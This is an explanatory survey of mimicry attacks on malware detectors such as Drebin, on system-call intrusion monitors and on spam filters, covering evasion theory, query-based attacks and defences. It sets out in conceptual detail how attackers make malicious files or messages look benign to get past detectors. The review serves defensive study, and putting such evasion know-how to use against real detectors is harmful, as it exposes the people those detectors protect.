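# Mimicry attacks on malware detectors: how malware is made to resemble benign software, and how well defences hold

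## What a malware detector measures, and what it means to look benign

Malware is software built to harm the people whose machines run it, for example by stealing their data or running up charges through premium text messages. A malware detector labels files or running programs as malicious or benign. In a mimicry attack, an attacker changes a malicious program, or the measurements a detector takes of it, until it resembles benign software closely enough to evade detection. The term dates from 2002 research on intrusion detection, and researchers now also use it for attacks on detectors of malicious PDF documents and Android apps.

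Detection has to be automated because there is so much malware. The antivirus company Kaspersky reported 21.6 million unique malicious files in 2018 (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020, *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection*) and 109.2 million in 2022 (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2023, *PAD*).

### From signatures to learned detectors

Traditional malware detection relies on signatures. An analyst extracts an identifier from a known piece of malware, the vendor adds it to a database, and the scanner compares each new suspicious file against that database. Li and colleagues write in their survey that extracting signatures is tedious, and that malware authors can get around them by encrypting or repacking a program, or by giving each copy a different form. Signatures also can't be made until someone has caught the malware.

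Vendors therefore added machine learning. A training algorithm takes a large set of files that people or other tools have labelled malicious or benign, and finds patterns that separate the two groups. The resulting model can flag a file nobody has examined before, provided it shares enough with the malicious examples. Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2021), in *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis*, list Windows Defender, Avast, Deep Instinct and Cylance among the commercial products that use machine learning. They also note that this approach assumes the files a detector meets in use come from the same distribution as its training files. An attacker who knows that a detector is in place has good reason to break that assumption.

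A learned detector takes as input a set of measurements called features. Static features are taken from the file without running it, and include the text strings it contains, the permissions it requests and the operating-system functions its code calls. Dynamic features are recorded while the program runs, and include the instructions it executes and the changes it makes to system settings. Dynamic analysis can catch code that a program decrypts or downloads only once it is running, which static analysis misses, but it is slow, and often too slow to be practical on a phone.

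### Drebin, from file to label

The Android detector Drebin is a convenient example because it is simple enough to follow by hand and many later attacks and defences use it. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014) designed it to run on the phone itself. One reason they gave, in the slides for their talk, was that the signature-based scanners then on the market could not identify unknown malware.

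Drebin uses only static features, which are strings extracted from an app's manifest and compiled code. The manifest is a file in which every Android app must declare what it needs. Four of the eight groups of strings come from the manifest and cover the hardware the app asks for, the permissions it requests, the names of its components, and the system messages it listens for. The other four come from the code and cover calls to functions that Android restricts, the permissions those calls actually use, calls that Arp and colleagues considered suspicious, and network addresses.

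Each distinct string is a yes-or-no feature. The original experiments had about 545,000 of them, so Drebin represents an app as a list of that many zeros and ones, called a feature vector, with a one for each string the app contains. Nearly all the entries are zero, since any one app contains only a tiny share of the strings.

The model that turns the vector into a label is linear. Training assigns each feature *s* a weight *w*ₛ, positive if the feature points towards malware and negative if it points towards benign software. The score of an app *x* is the sum of the weights of the features it contains:

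*f*(*x*) = Σ *w*ₛ, over all features *s* present in *x*

If the score exceeds a threshold *t*, the label is "malicious"; otherwise it is "benign". FakeInstaller, for example, is a malware family that hides in repackaged versions of popular apps and sends expensive text messages. The five features that counted most against it were a call that sends a text message (1.12), the permission to send one (0.84), telephone hardware (0.57), a second message-sending call (0.52) and the permission to read the phone's state (0.50). An app with all five starts with 3.55 points towards a malicious label, and its score can fall only if it loses some of these features or gains others with negative weights.

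Arp and colleagues tested Drebin on 123,453 benign apps and 5,560 malicious ones from 2010 to 2012, training on two thirds of the data and measuring on the rest. An app was labelled malicious if at least two of ten commercial scanners had flagged it. Drebin detected 94% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly flagged one benign app in a hundred. Lowering the detection threshold catches more malware but raises more false alarms. The average US smartphone held 41 apps in 2012, so a 1% rate would produce at least one false alarm on roughly one phone in three. The commercial scanners in the same comparison had false positive rates of 0.3% or less.

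Drebin's mistakes show that its score measures how strongly an app's features were associated with malware in training, which is only correlated with harm. Most of the benign apps it flagged used text messaging and accessed sensitive data, as much malware does. It also regularly classified Gappusin malware as benign, although nobody had disguised those samples to evade it. Gappusin mainly downloads other malicious apps, so its own file contains few of the features that training had linked to malware.

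Other detectors replace one or more of these parts. MalConv, a neural network for Windows programs, takes a file's raw bytes, up to about two megabytes, and learns its own features instead of using a list that people wrote. In each case, a feature extraction function φ still turns a file *z* into a vector *x* = φ(*z*), a model turns *x* into a score, and a threshold turns the score into a label.

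### Evasion, poisoning and what the attacker knows

Attackers can interfere with a detector during training or after it. In a poisoning attack, they tamper with the training data so that the detector learns the wrong patterns. This is plausible because anyone can submit files to the shared platforms from which vendors collect samples. In an evasion attack, they change a malicious input so that the trained detector labels it benign. This literature mostly uses "mimicry" to mean a form of evasion. Arp and colleagues listed both mimicry and poisoning among Drebin's limitations, and wrote that an attacker might lower an app's score by adding benign features to it.

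Researchers usually report an evasion attack by its success rate, the share of malicious samples that the detector labels benign after the attack. Interpreting this rate requires knowing how much unaltered malware the detector already misses, which was 6% for Drebin.

The difficulty of evasion depends heavily on what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes three cases in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's design and settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. A gray-box attacker is somewhere in between, and might know which features a detector uses but not its weights. NIST treats the white-box case mainly as a worst-case test and regards black-box attacks as the most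 practical.

Each submission to a detector is a query, and an attacker learns more from it if the detector returns a score rather than only a label. If removing one feature lowers the score from 3.5 to 3.0, the attacker knows that the change helped and by how much. A label stays "malicious" until the sample crosses the threshold, so it doesn't reveal partial improvements. NIST calls attacks that use scores score-based and attacks that use only labels decision-based. It reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than a thousand queries, but that figure is for machine-learning classifiers in general, and malware detectors pose extra difficulties.

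White-box attackers can take a shortcut by using the gradient, which lists the score's derivative with respect to each feature. Each derivative gives the direction and size of the score's response to a small change in that feature. For a linear model like Drebin's, the gradient is the list of weights. For a neural network, the attacker must compute it for each input, which requires full access to the model. Some gradient-free attacks repeatedly change the sample, check that it still works, query the detector, and keep the change if the result is no worse. Li and colleagues call this heuristic search in their survey. Other gradient-free attacks make no queries and rely on data about benign files.

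Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, sorted attackers on Drebin into five levels of increasing knowledge. The first does nothing to the malware. The second runs it through a commercial obfuscation tool, which scrambles code to protect it from copying, without tailoring the result to the detector. The third, which they call the mimicry attacker, knows the feature list and has collected malicious and benign apps. The fourth also knows which learning algorithm the detector uses, and can train a substitute model to practise on. The fifth knows the detector completely. The scale is useful because most published attacks fit somewhere on it, whatever their inventors called them.

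Some systems also use an adversary detector, a second model that flags inputs that look manipulated. An attacker may or may not know about it. An attack that does not account for it is called oblivious, and an attack designed to evade both models is called adaptive.

### Changing the numbers and changing the program

A feature-space attack assumes that the attacker can edit a feature vector directly, turning a zero into a one wherever that lowers the score. A problem-space attack changes a real file, which must then produce a vector that the detector labels benign. Much of the research stays with vectors, which are quick to change and easy to compare. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) counted more than 1,600 papers on attacks against machine learning over six years. About 40 concerned malware, and many of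 those worked only in the feature space.

An attacker can follow an image classifier's gradient back to the pixels, because the pixels are the input. Each pixel can take any value from 0 to 255, and a small change to many of them leaves a picture that a person still recognises. This is harder with software because, as *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) explains, the function that maps files to features is usually neither invertible nor differentiable. A feature vector of zeros and ones does not identify a single program, and there may be no working program that matches it.

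Features of software are also discrete. An app either requests a permission or doesn't, so if a gradient method recommends adding 0.4 of a permission, the attacker has to round that value. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, measured the effect of this rounding. They ran one standard gradient attack against an undefended neural network for detecting Android malware and changed only the rounding rule. The attack succeeded 49% of the time with the better of two common rules and 100% of the time with their own.

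The malware must also still work after it is modified. A feature may be essential to the attack, as the text-message permission is for FakeInstaller. Demontis and colleagues considered it generally safe to add features to an Android app, at least in the manifest, because an extra permission does not affect what the app already does. Removing features is much harder because an app that loses a permission also loses the functions that depend on it, and a careless deletion in the code can stop the app from running.

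Pierazzi and colleagues turned such points into four constraints on any realistic attack. The attacker can make only certain changes. The changed program must keep its original behaviour, which researchers check with tests because no general procedure can prove that two programs are equivalent. It must look plausible to a person who inspects it. The changes must also survive ordinary clean-up, such as a tool that strips out unused code or permissions. Pierazzi and colleagues also introduced the idea of side-effect features, the extra features that a working piece of code usually switches on along with the one the attacker wants. Because of them, the resulting feature vector seldom matches the planned one exactly.

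### Looking different and looking benign

Li and colleagues' survey formally defines mimicry as choosing, among the changes that leave a malicious file working, those that minimise its distance to some file in a collection of benign ones. Because this definition doesn't involve the detector, the same altered file can be tried on any detector, but success is not guaranteed. If the attacker measures distance with one set of features and the detector uses another, a close imitation may still score as malicious. An evasive file can also score below the detection threshold without resembling any real program.

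This separates mimicry from older ways of evading signatures. Polymorphism changes the form of malware from copy to copy, and encryption hides its content until it runs. Both make a sample look different from known malware, but they don't make it look like benign software. Fogla, Sharif and colleagues (2006) made this distinction for network intrusion detection in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*. They observed that polymorphic techniques make attack instances look different from each other but cannot make them look normal, so a system that models normal traffic can still detect them. They proposed an attack that also matches the statistics of normal traffic, and suggested viewing it as a subclass of mimicry.

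Drebin also withstands some changes to an app better than others. According to Arp and colleagues, repackaging an app, reordering its code or padding it with junk does not affect the detector, because the strings it relies on are still there. Encrypting the code is more serious because it hides those strings from static analysis. But the routines that unpack hidden code are also visible, and Demontis and colleagues argue that their presence is a reason to send the app for dynamic analysis.

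Researchers use the word "mimicry" for attackers with very different resources. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017), a study of PDF detectors, assumes an attacker who knows all the features the detector uses. The attacker in Demontis and colleagues' work also needs the feature list, plus a dataset of benign and malicious apps, but never queries the detector. In Li and colleagues' PAD paper, the attacker does not know the model's internals but can query the detector and use benign examples. The attack still operates on the detector's own features.

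The threat depends on what the attacker has access to. A feature list may be public, as Drebin's is, or a trade secret. Anyone can get benign files, while querying the detector takes time and can expose the attacker. Li and colleagues' survey concluded that knowing the defender's features is critical when an attacker develops an attack on a substitute model and then uses it against the real one. Mimicry success rates are therefore comparable only if the attackers had similar access. A high rate for an attacker who had the feature list is weak evidence of how well an attacker without it would do.

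## Theory: when malicious activity can pass as normal

Even an attacker who knows exactly how a detector works must find harmful behaviour that the detector will accept, and there may be none. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, expressed this requirement as a condition that a computer can check, and introduced the term "mimicry attack".

### The overlap condition

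Wagner and Soto studied monitors that watch the programs on a single computer. A program has to ask the operating system to open a file, send data over a network or start another program, and each such request is a system call. In a design by Forrest and colleagues, modelled on the human immune system, the monitor first records a program's calls while nobody is attacking it, and stores every run of six consecutive calls in a database. It then watches the same program and counts the runs that are missing from the database. Attacks tend to produce many of them. Unlike Drebin, this monitor needs no examples of malware, because it learns only what is normal and treats departures from it as suspicious. It ignores the details of each call, such as which file the program opened.

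Write *A* for the set of call sequences, or traces, that the monitor accepts without an alarm, and *M* for the set of traces that achieve the attacker's goal. Mimicry is possible exactly when the two sets share at least one member:

*A* ∩ *M* ≠ ∅

*M* is usually large because an attacker can reach the same goal in many ways. For example, the attacker can insert calls that do not affect the outcome. Wagner and Soto found that nearly every system call could serve as such filler, because the monitors of the time did not check whether a call had succeeded.

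Suppose a program makes only the calls *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and the monitor checks pairs instead of runs of six. If the training trace was *abcabcd*, the database holds *ab*, *bc*, *ca* and *cd*. An attacker needs *a* and then *d*, but the trace *ad* raises an alarm because that pair is not in the database. If *b* and *c* are harmless filler, *abcd* achieves the same goal using only stored pairs, so *A* and *M* overlap. If the attacker needed *d* before *a*, no filler would help, because no stored pair begins with *d*. Short runs describe normal behaviour only loosely, because *A* contains every trace that can be assembled from them, including traces such as *abcabcabcd* that never occurred in training.

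A computer can settle the question because both sets are regular languages, meaning that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise their members by reading one symbol at a time. The monitor's state is the last letter it saw in the example, and the last five calls when it checks runs of six. Another machine tracks how much of the attack is complete. Running the two side by side gives a combined machine with at most fifteen states in the example, because the monitor has five, counting the start, and the attack has three stages. A search from the starting state either reaches a completed attack without an alarm, which is a mimicry trace, or visits every reachable state without finding one, which shows that no such trace exists. The time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the machines. Monitors that tolerate a few unfamiliar runs can be checked the same way, with extra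 states to count the mismatches.

Wagner and Soto assumed that the attacker knows the monitor's algorithm, can predict most of its database by looking at similar machines, and can take control of the program without raising an alarm. They argued that the last assumption often holds because the break-in may involve no system calls. An attacker who knows only part of *A* can still look for an overlap within that part.

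### The test on pH

Wagner and Soto tested pH, the only monitor whose full source code they could obtain. pH slows a program down when its calls look abnormal, doubling the delay for each mismatched run among the last 128 calls. They trained it for two days on a file-transfer server that handled hundreds of large downloads, and confirmed that it detected an existing attack on that server.

They then built *A* from pH's database and *M* from the attack with filler allowed anywhere. The search found no overlap, because three of the attack's calls were unreachable through the normal database and no amount of filler could hide them. Wagner and Soto then changed the goal to a different harmful result that needed none of those three calls. This time the search found a trace that would cause no mismatches, so no setting of pH's alarm threshold would have caught it. The work took a few hours of trial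 and error, although each search ran in under a second.

An empty overlap rules out only the variants the analyst included in *M*, and an attacker may settle for a goal the analyst did not consider.

Wagner and Soto acknowledged the limits of the positive result. They checked the altered attack's trace with a stricter monitor of the same type as pH, but never ran the attack against a machine protected by pH. They tested one attack on one server program, under one configuration of one operating system. They also did not measure how well an attacker could predict the database on somebody else's machine. They thought the experiment established that the risk exists but gave too little data to assess its size.

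### Defences for system-call monitors

Wagner and Soto advised designers to record which calls fail, check the arguments passed with each call, and keep the database of normal behaviour as small and precise as possible, all of which shrink *A*.

Mutz, Valeur and colleagues, in *Anomalous System Call Detection*, built a monitor around the arguments. It ignores the order of calls altogether and learns, for each program and each type of call, what normal arguments look like. One of its models concerns the length of text arguments such as file names. If the lengths seen in training have mean μ and variance σ², the model gives an argument of length *l* greater than μ the probability

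*p*(*l*) = σ² / (*l* − μ)²

With a mean of 20 characters and a variance of 100, a string of 120 characters gets a probability of 100/(120 − 20)², or 1%. Padding the string lowers this figure further. Other models examine features such as the mix of characters, and a Bayesian network combines the models' results because their scores often conflict.

Mutz and colleagues tested the monitor on attacks that had escaped earlier systems, on a well-known evaluation dataset and on data from a real internet server, and called the results promising. Their approach assumes that an attack shows up in the arguments of system calls and that those arguments differ substantially from normal ones. It would miss an attack that does its harm with ordinary arguments, or one that makes no system calls, such as one that causes a program to compute wrong answers. Wagner and Soto thought attacks without system calls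 could do only limited damage.

Bruschi, Cavallaro and Lanzi, in *An Efficient Technique for Preventing Mimicry and Impossible Paths Execution Attacks*, tried to make *A* unpredictable without changing the monitor. They modified the operating system to insert dummy calls, which do nothing, among the program's genuine ones in a pattern the attacker does not know. The monitor learns normal behaviour with this noise included. The system recognises genuine calls by the memory location they come from, so injected code gets no noise and its trace doesn't match what the monitor learned. To limit the slowdown, they concentrated on 22 calls that earlier research had identified as dangerous, and on the calls close to them. A test web server ran 5.9% slower. They conceded that an attacker could still succeed by predicting the noise, or by using one of a few published techniques that do not depend on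 injected calls in the same way.

More recent monitors analyse provenance graphs, which record how processes, files and network connections on a computer affect one another. Goyal, Han and colleagues, in *Sometimes, You Aren’t What You Do*, returned to Wagner and Soto's question of whether malicious acts differ innately from normal ones, and found that these monitors are still open to mimicry because of systematic design choices. Their attack adds benign structure to the graph of a malicious activity. *ProvAgent* (2026) lists three detectors, StreamSpot, Unicorn and ProvDetector, as highly vulnerable to such attacks, and reports stable performance for its own. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) found little effect on detectors that judge individual nodes or connections instead of larger pieces of the graph. Both papers reused the published attack, which Goyal and colleagues had designed for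 other detectors, so the results are weak evidence of how these newer designs would hold up against an attacker who had studied them.

### Learning to evade through queries

Wagner and Soto's attacker analyses a copy of the detector offline. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) considers a black-box attacker whose membership queries return only labels.

Evasion alone is too easy a goal, since an attacker could always submit something harmless. Lowd and Meek therefore gave each input a cost that measures how far it is from what the attacker wanted:

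cost(*x*) = Σ *c*ᵢ |*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|, over all features *i*

Here *b* is the attacker's ideal input, and *c*ᵢ is the cost of changing feature *i* by one unit. For a spammer, *b* is the message with the best sales pitch, and *c*ᵢ is higher for the product's name than for most other words. The attacker starts with one input that the detector labels malicious and one that it labels benign, and must find a benign-labelled input whose cost is close to the lowest possible, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with problem size.

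Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker who sees only a detector's labels can find a near-optimal evasion if the detector is linear, meaning that it adds up weighted features as Drebin does. When the features are continuous, the attacker can get within a factor of 1 + ε of the lowest cost, for any ε greater than zero, where cost is a weighted measure of the changes made. The proof relies on the attacker needing to change only one feature. Suppose the attacker must lower the score by 6, and one feature has weight 2 and costs 1 per unit, while another has weight 3 and costs 2 per unit. Changing only the first feature costs 3, changing only the second costs 4, and any mixture costs something in between. The best choice is always the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. To estimate the weights, the attacker finds a point just on the benign side of the boundary and moves along one feature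 at a time until the label flips. The shorter the distance, the larger the weight. Binary search locates each flip as precisely as needed, and ε allows for the remaining error.

Yes-or-no features are harder because each can change only once, so changing a single feature may not be enough to make the label benign. Lowd and Meek assumed that all changes are equally undesirable to the attacker, and proved that the attacker can get a benign label with at most twice the minimum number of changes. Their method starts from the benign example and lists its differences from the attacker's ideal input. It then undoes any one difference, or replaces any two with a single new one, whenever the label stays benign, and stops when neither step is possible.

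A small example shows why the method's result can't be much worse than the best solution. Suppose the score must fall by 6, the best solution needs three changes, and the method has stopped with seven. At least one of the three best changes must lower the score by 2 or more. None of the seven is unnecessary, so any six of them lower the score by less than 6 in total. If those six are split into three pairs, at least one pair lowers the score by less than 2. Replacing that pair with the change that lowers it by 2 or more would keep the benign label with one fewer change, so the method could not have stopped at seven. The full proof also handles changes that the two solutions share.

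An attacker never has to work out the whole detector, because finding a near-optimal evasion is easier. For yes-or-no features, Lowd and Meek showed that even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the label is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. In their spam-filter experiments, the messages they found were closer to optimal than the required factor of 2.

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the continuous result to detectors for which either the malicious or the benign region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. This covers some anomaly detectors that draw a sphere around normal data. The number of queries needed to reconstruct the boundary of such a region can grow exponentially with the number of features, but Nelson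 and colleagues showed that the number needed to find a small change that evades detection does not. Their methods keep an upper and a lower bound on the smallest such change and narrow the gap by binary search. If the upper bound starts at sixteen times the lower one, five steps bring the two within 10% of each other.

These theorems do not cover every detector. Lowd and Meek described one that labels only two inputs benign. An attacker who starts with the input that suits them less can find the other only by luck or by an exponential search. The positive results also assume that the attacker knows the features and can query any feature vector, and that the detector does not change during the search. Nelson and colleagues did not account for the attacker's need to stay hidden, though they acknowledged that queries close to the intended attack make the attacker's purpose easier to infer.

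The cost function is the part of the theory that fits malware least well. The factor-of-2 theorem assumes that every change has the same cost, so removing FakeInstaller's permission to send text messages counts the same as adding an irrelevant permission. The lowest-cost vector may therefore not correspond to any working malware.

### Worst cases and approximate answers

The polymorphic blending attack, which matches the statistics of normal network traffic, poses a harder computational problem than padding a trace with filler. In *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems*, Fogla and Lee (2006) again modelled the detectors as finite-state machines, some with a probability on each step for how often a pattern occurs in normal traffic. The attacker re-encodes the harmful part of a message with a key, and the attack succeeds only if the detector accepts both the encoded part and the key sent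 with it. Fogla and Lee proved that deciding whether such a key exists is NP-complete, even for very simple encodings.

Wagner and Soto's check runs in polynomial time because an attacker can choose filler calls one at a time, subject only to the few calls before them. A key, however, affects many positions in the message at once, so a value that helps in one place can cause a mismatch in another. Fogla and Lee's proof uses this dependence to encode a standard logic puzzle, in which a set of true-or-false variables must satisfy a list of conditions. Each variable becomes part of the key, and each condition becomes a section of the machine that accepts the message only if the condition holds. A fast general method for finding keys would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

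This gives defenders little protection, because NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases and exact answers. Detectors allow some deviation from the normal profile to avoid false alarms, so an attacker needs only an approximate match. Fogla and Lee translated the problem into a form that existing optimisation software can process. For the simpler of two versions of PAYL, a network detector, the software came within 0.2% of the optimum in 6.5 seconds on average.

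Fogla and Lee assume an attacker who knows the detector's features and algorithm, has a sample of normal traffic and can roughly guess the alarm threshold. Their analysis also fixes the message layout and the type of encoding, so a proof that no key exists would not rule out an attack of another form. They used the same model to propose a way to strengthen a detector, but left its detailed analysis for later. Some steps in the machine add a lot to the anomaly score of normal messages and little to that of blended attacks. Leaving these steps out of the score would let the defender lower the alarm threshold without raising many more false alarms.

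### When an evasive file exists

Traces and vectors are still a step away from a file that runs. Pierazzi and colleagues, whose four constraints on realistic attacks include preserving the malware's behaviour, also worked out when an evasive file must exist. Let *x* be the feature vector of the original malware and δ the change the attacker would like to make to it. The modified file has the vector

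*x* + δ + η

where η stands for the side-effect features that come with making the file work.

Pierazzi and colleagues proved that an evasive file can exist only if some permitted change δ to the feature vector *x* makes the detector label *x* + δ benign, because any evasive file has its own vector, which differs from *x* by such a δ. A defender who could show that no permitted change works would therefore have ruled out every real attack, provided the list of permitted changes is complete. Researchers often cap the number of features an attacker may alter, a limit borrowed from work on images, but Pierazzi and colleagues argue that such limits matter less for software.

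They also proved that an evasive file exists if an evasive vector exists and the attacker can turn every permitted change to the vector into a valid change to the file, with no side effects. Attackers can roughly do this with the pixels of an image, but seldom with software, where adding one function call may require valid parameters and other code that the call depends on. The condition is also stronger than necessary, since one evasive vector that the attacker can reach exactly would be enough. Pierazzi and colleagues add that if exact changes are possible for only some features, the attacker can restrict the search to those.

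Most malware falls between the two conditions, where the outcome depends on the side effects, η. For example, an app might score 3.55, the total for FakeInstaller's five strongest features, against a threshold of 2. Adding benign features with a total weight of −2 would lower the planned vector's score to 1.55, below the threshold. If the code that carries those features also brings in others with a total weight of 0.6, the real file scores 2.15 and the detector still flags it. Side effects can just as easily lower the score, and the attacker generally cannot calculate them in advance. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore expect attackers to rely on heuristic search, sometimes with the gradient as a rough guide.

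Whether an evasive file exists also depends on which files count as valid, and researchers disagree about this. *DroidBreaker* (2026) accepts that a modified app must keep its behaviour. But it argues that the app need not survive clean-up tools, because no machine-learning malware detector so far includes them, or look plausible to a human analyst if it only has to pass an automated detector. Dropping these two constraints allows more attacks, so a detector could be secure under the stricter definition of a valid file but open to evasion under the looser one.

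Some detectors are designed so that no malicious file can evade them. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that monotonic models, whose score cannot fall as their features increase, can provide this guarantee, and that every robust detector contains a monotonic one in some form. *Phantomware* (2026) argues more generally that a detector may correctly flag every working variant of a piece of malware, and that even when an evasive variant exists, no fixed number of attempts guarantees that a search will find it. Wagner and Soto's search does have a guarantee, because their sets have a finite description that a computer can search completely, whereas the working variants of a real program do not. But the *Phantomware* argument shows only that the set of evasive variants can be empty, which is also true of a useless detector that labels every file malicious.

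## Experiments on spam filters and network intrusion detectors

Mimicry is easier for spammers than for malware authors, because extra words don't stop an email from working. Adding a word also changes only one feature in a word-based filter, so spammers rarely face the side effects that Pierazzi and colleagues described for software. Experiments on spam filters therefore show how well mimicry works when the attacker can add almost anything.

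### Good words

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek tested attacks in which a spammer adds words that are typical of legitimate email. They did this in the same year that they published their theorems on evasion through queries. They used messages that Hotmail users had volunteered to label as spam or legitimate. They trained filters on 500,000 messages from before May 2004 and tested them on 10,000 that other users received in the first eight days of May. The filters used just under 290,000 features, which included the words in the subject and body and some properties of the message headers.

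They compared two types of filter. Naive Bayes, the most popular at the time, calculates each word's weight separately from how often the word occurs in spam and in legitimate email:

*w* = log [ *P*(word | spam) / *P*(word | legitimate) ]

The weight is positive for words more common in spam and negative for words more common in legitimate email. A maximum entropy filter, also known as logistic regression, instead sets all the weights together to predict the labels as well as possible. Both filters score a message by adding up weights, as Drebin does for an app.

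Lowd and Meek set the thresholds so that each filter wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate email. They attributed part of this high rate to users mislabelling messages or disagreeing about what counts as spam. In a brief trial at 5%, the filters were easier to evade. At 10%, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes.

To compare the filters under attack, they rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Any list of words whose weights add up to −1 then gets half of the blocked spam through, so they could calculate the number of words a spammer needs directly from the weights.

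In a passive attack, the spammer gets no feedback from the filter and has to guess which words are good. Adding random dictionary words usually made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers were already padding their messages with them. Common English words helped, but the spammer usually needed more than a thousand of them. The best guesses were words that are common in ordinary writing and rare in spam. With the most suitable collection of text, 112 such words were enough against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy.

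Those two figures overstate how well a passive attacker would do, because a spammer with no feedback couldn't tell which collection of words to use. The 1987 news articles worked best against naive Bayes but worst against maximum entropy, where the spammer needed 735 words.

In an active attack, the spammer sends test messages to an account behind the filter and sees which ones are blocked. The spammer first finds a message so close to the threshold that a single word can change its label, then adds dictionary words to it one at a time to find the "good" words, those that make the filter accept it. A longer search also ranks the good words and keeps the strongest. The table shows how many words are needed to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

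| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Active, any good words | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Active, best good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Whether 60,000 test messages are worth sending depends on the target. Lowd and Meek reasoned that sending 100,000 would be reasonable to get 10 million emails past a filter, while even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. The more efficient search often needed fewer queries than its average, and more than 60% of the time it found 100 good words in under 1,000 queries.

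### Why the more accurate filter was easier to fool

The naive Bayes filter was somewhat easier to evade than the maximum entropy filter when the attacker guessed good words, but much harder when the attacker could test them. The two filters gave good words nearly the same average weight, −0.024 for naive Bayes and −0.023 for maximum entropy, but the most negative weight was −0.13 for naive Bayes and −0.63 for maximum entropy. A single word could therefore move the median blocked message almost two thirds of the way to the maximum entropy filter's threshold. An attacker is unlikely to guess many such words but will find them by testing.

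Suppose a filter blocks every message that scores 0 or more, and a spam message scores 1.0. The four good words that lower the score most have weights of −0.40, −0.30, −0.20 and −0.15. Adding the first three brings the score down to 0.10, which is still too high, and adding the fourth brings it to −0.05, so the message gets through. If the designer retrains the filter so that no weight can go below −0.10, ten good words at that limit bring the score only to 0, which is still blocked, so the spammer needs at least eleven.

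Large weights improve a filter's accuracy when nobody is trying to exploit them, because a word that occurs almost only in legitimate email is strong evidence that a message is legitimate. But a spammer can easily add that word to spam, so a filter's accuracy on ordinary email is a poor predictor of its accuracy under attack.

### Smaller weights, noise and retraining

To make the maximum entropy filter harder to evade, Lowd and Meek retrained it with a heavier penalty on large weights. Spammers then needed 60% to 100% more words and up to three times as many queries, but the filter was still easier to evade than naive Bayes. An even heavier penalty might have helped more, but they expected it to make the filter less accurate on ordinary email.

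They also considered having the filter give inconsistent answers to confuse anyone sending test messages, and judged this ineffective without running an experiment. If the filter gives wrong answers at a fixed rate, the attacker can repeat each test and average the results. If it makes more mistakes near the threshold, the attacker can infer from them that the threshold is close. In both cases, the filter also makes more errors on real email.

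Retraining was the only defence they found effective. They added good words to the spam in half of the test messages, retrained the filters with that half included, and measured how much spam the old and new filters blocked in the other half. Before retraining, the attacks cut the amount of blocked spam by 63% to 87% for naive Bayes and by almost 100% for maximum entropy. After retraining, the losses were close to zero for both filters, and both still did well on spam without good words.

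This result is probably too favourable to the defender. Lowd and Meek tested the retrained filters on good words from the same 1,000-word lists used to retrain them. They also gave the new messages extra weight by duplicating them, and chose the number of copies that gave the best results on the test data. The experiment, which they called preliminary, did not include a spammer who goes back to the retrained filter and searches for new words.

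Retraining assumes that the defender adapts faster than the attacker. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" this is true, but their figures give some reason for doubt, since a spammer could often find a new word list with fewer than a thousand test messages. The defender has to collect and label examples of the new spam before the filter can learn from them, and some of that spam will already have reached users.

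Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, confirmed on another collection of email that retraining helps. After they added 30 good words to half of the spam in the training data, good words in new messages began to count as evidence of spam. But they pointed out that this works only if spammers keep using the same good words.

*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) studies the race between attackers and network intrusion detectors. Its experiments assume that the detector retrains every day, and that attackers know enough about it to compute gradients but need at least a day or two to turn that knowledge into an attack. The experiments compare attacks based on current knowledge with attacks based on knowledge one or two days old. The paper concludes that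 evasion is especially impractical against detectors that keep learning. This conclusion depends on the attackers' delay, which automation could shorten.

### Scoring the parts of a message separately

Ordinary spam filters add the evidence from the whole email into one total, so good words (those typical of legitimate email) can cancel out bad ones. Jorgensen and colleagues wanted a filter that could withstand good words it had never seen in spam. They divided each email into segments and used multiple-instance learning, training a version of logistic regression that treats the whole email as spam if at least one segment looks like spam.

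The best of their four ways of dividing an email sorts its words into three groups, according to whether they were typical of spam, typical of legitimate email or neutral in the training data. Any good words a spammer adds then go into the legitimate group. In the example above, the four good words would lower the score of that group but not of the spam group, which made the message score 1.0.

One experiment on spam filters used 36,674 messages from a public collection, sorted by date so that each filter trained on older email and was tested on newer email. Up to 500 "good words", which are common in legitimate email, were then added to half of the spam. Each filter was set so that 90% of the messages it blocked were spam, and was scored on recall, the share of all spam that it caught.

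| Filter | Recall without good words | Recall with 500 good words |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-instance, grouped by type of word | 0.963 | 0.927 |
| Multiple-instance, message cut in half | 0.972 | 0.673 |
| Logistic regression | 0.986 | 0.567 |
| Support vector machine (another linear filter) | 0.984 | 0.531 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.984 | 0.500 |

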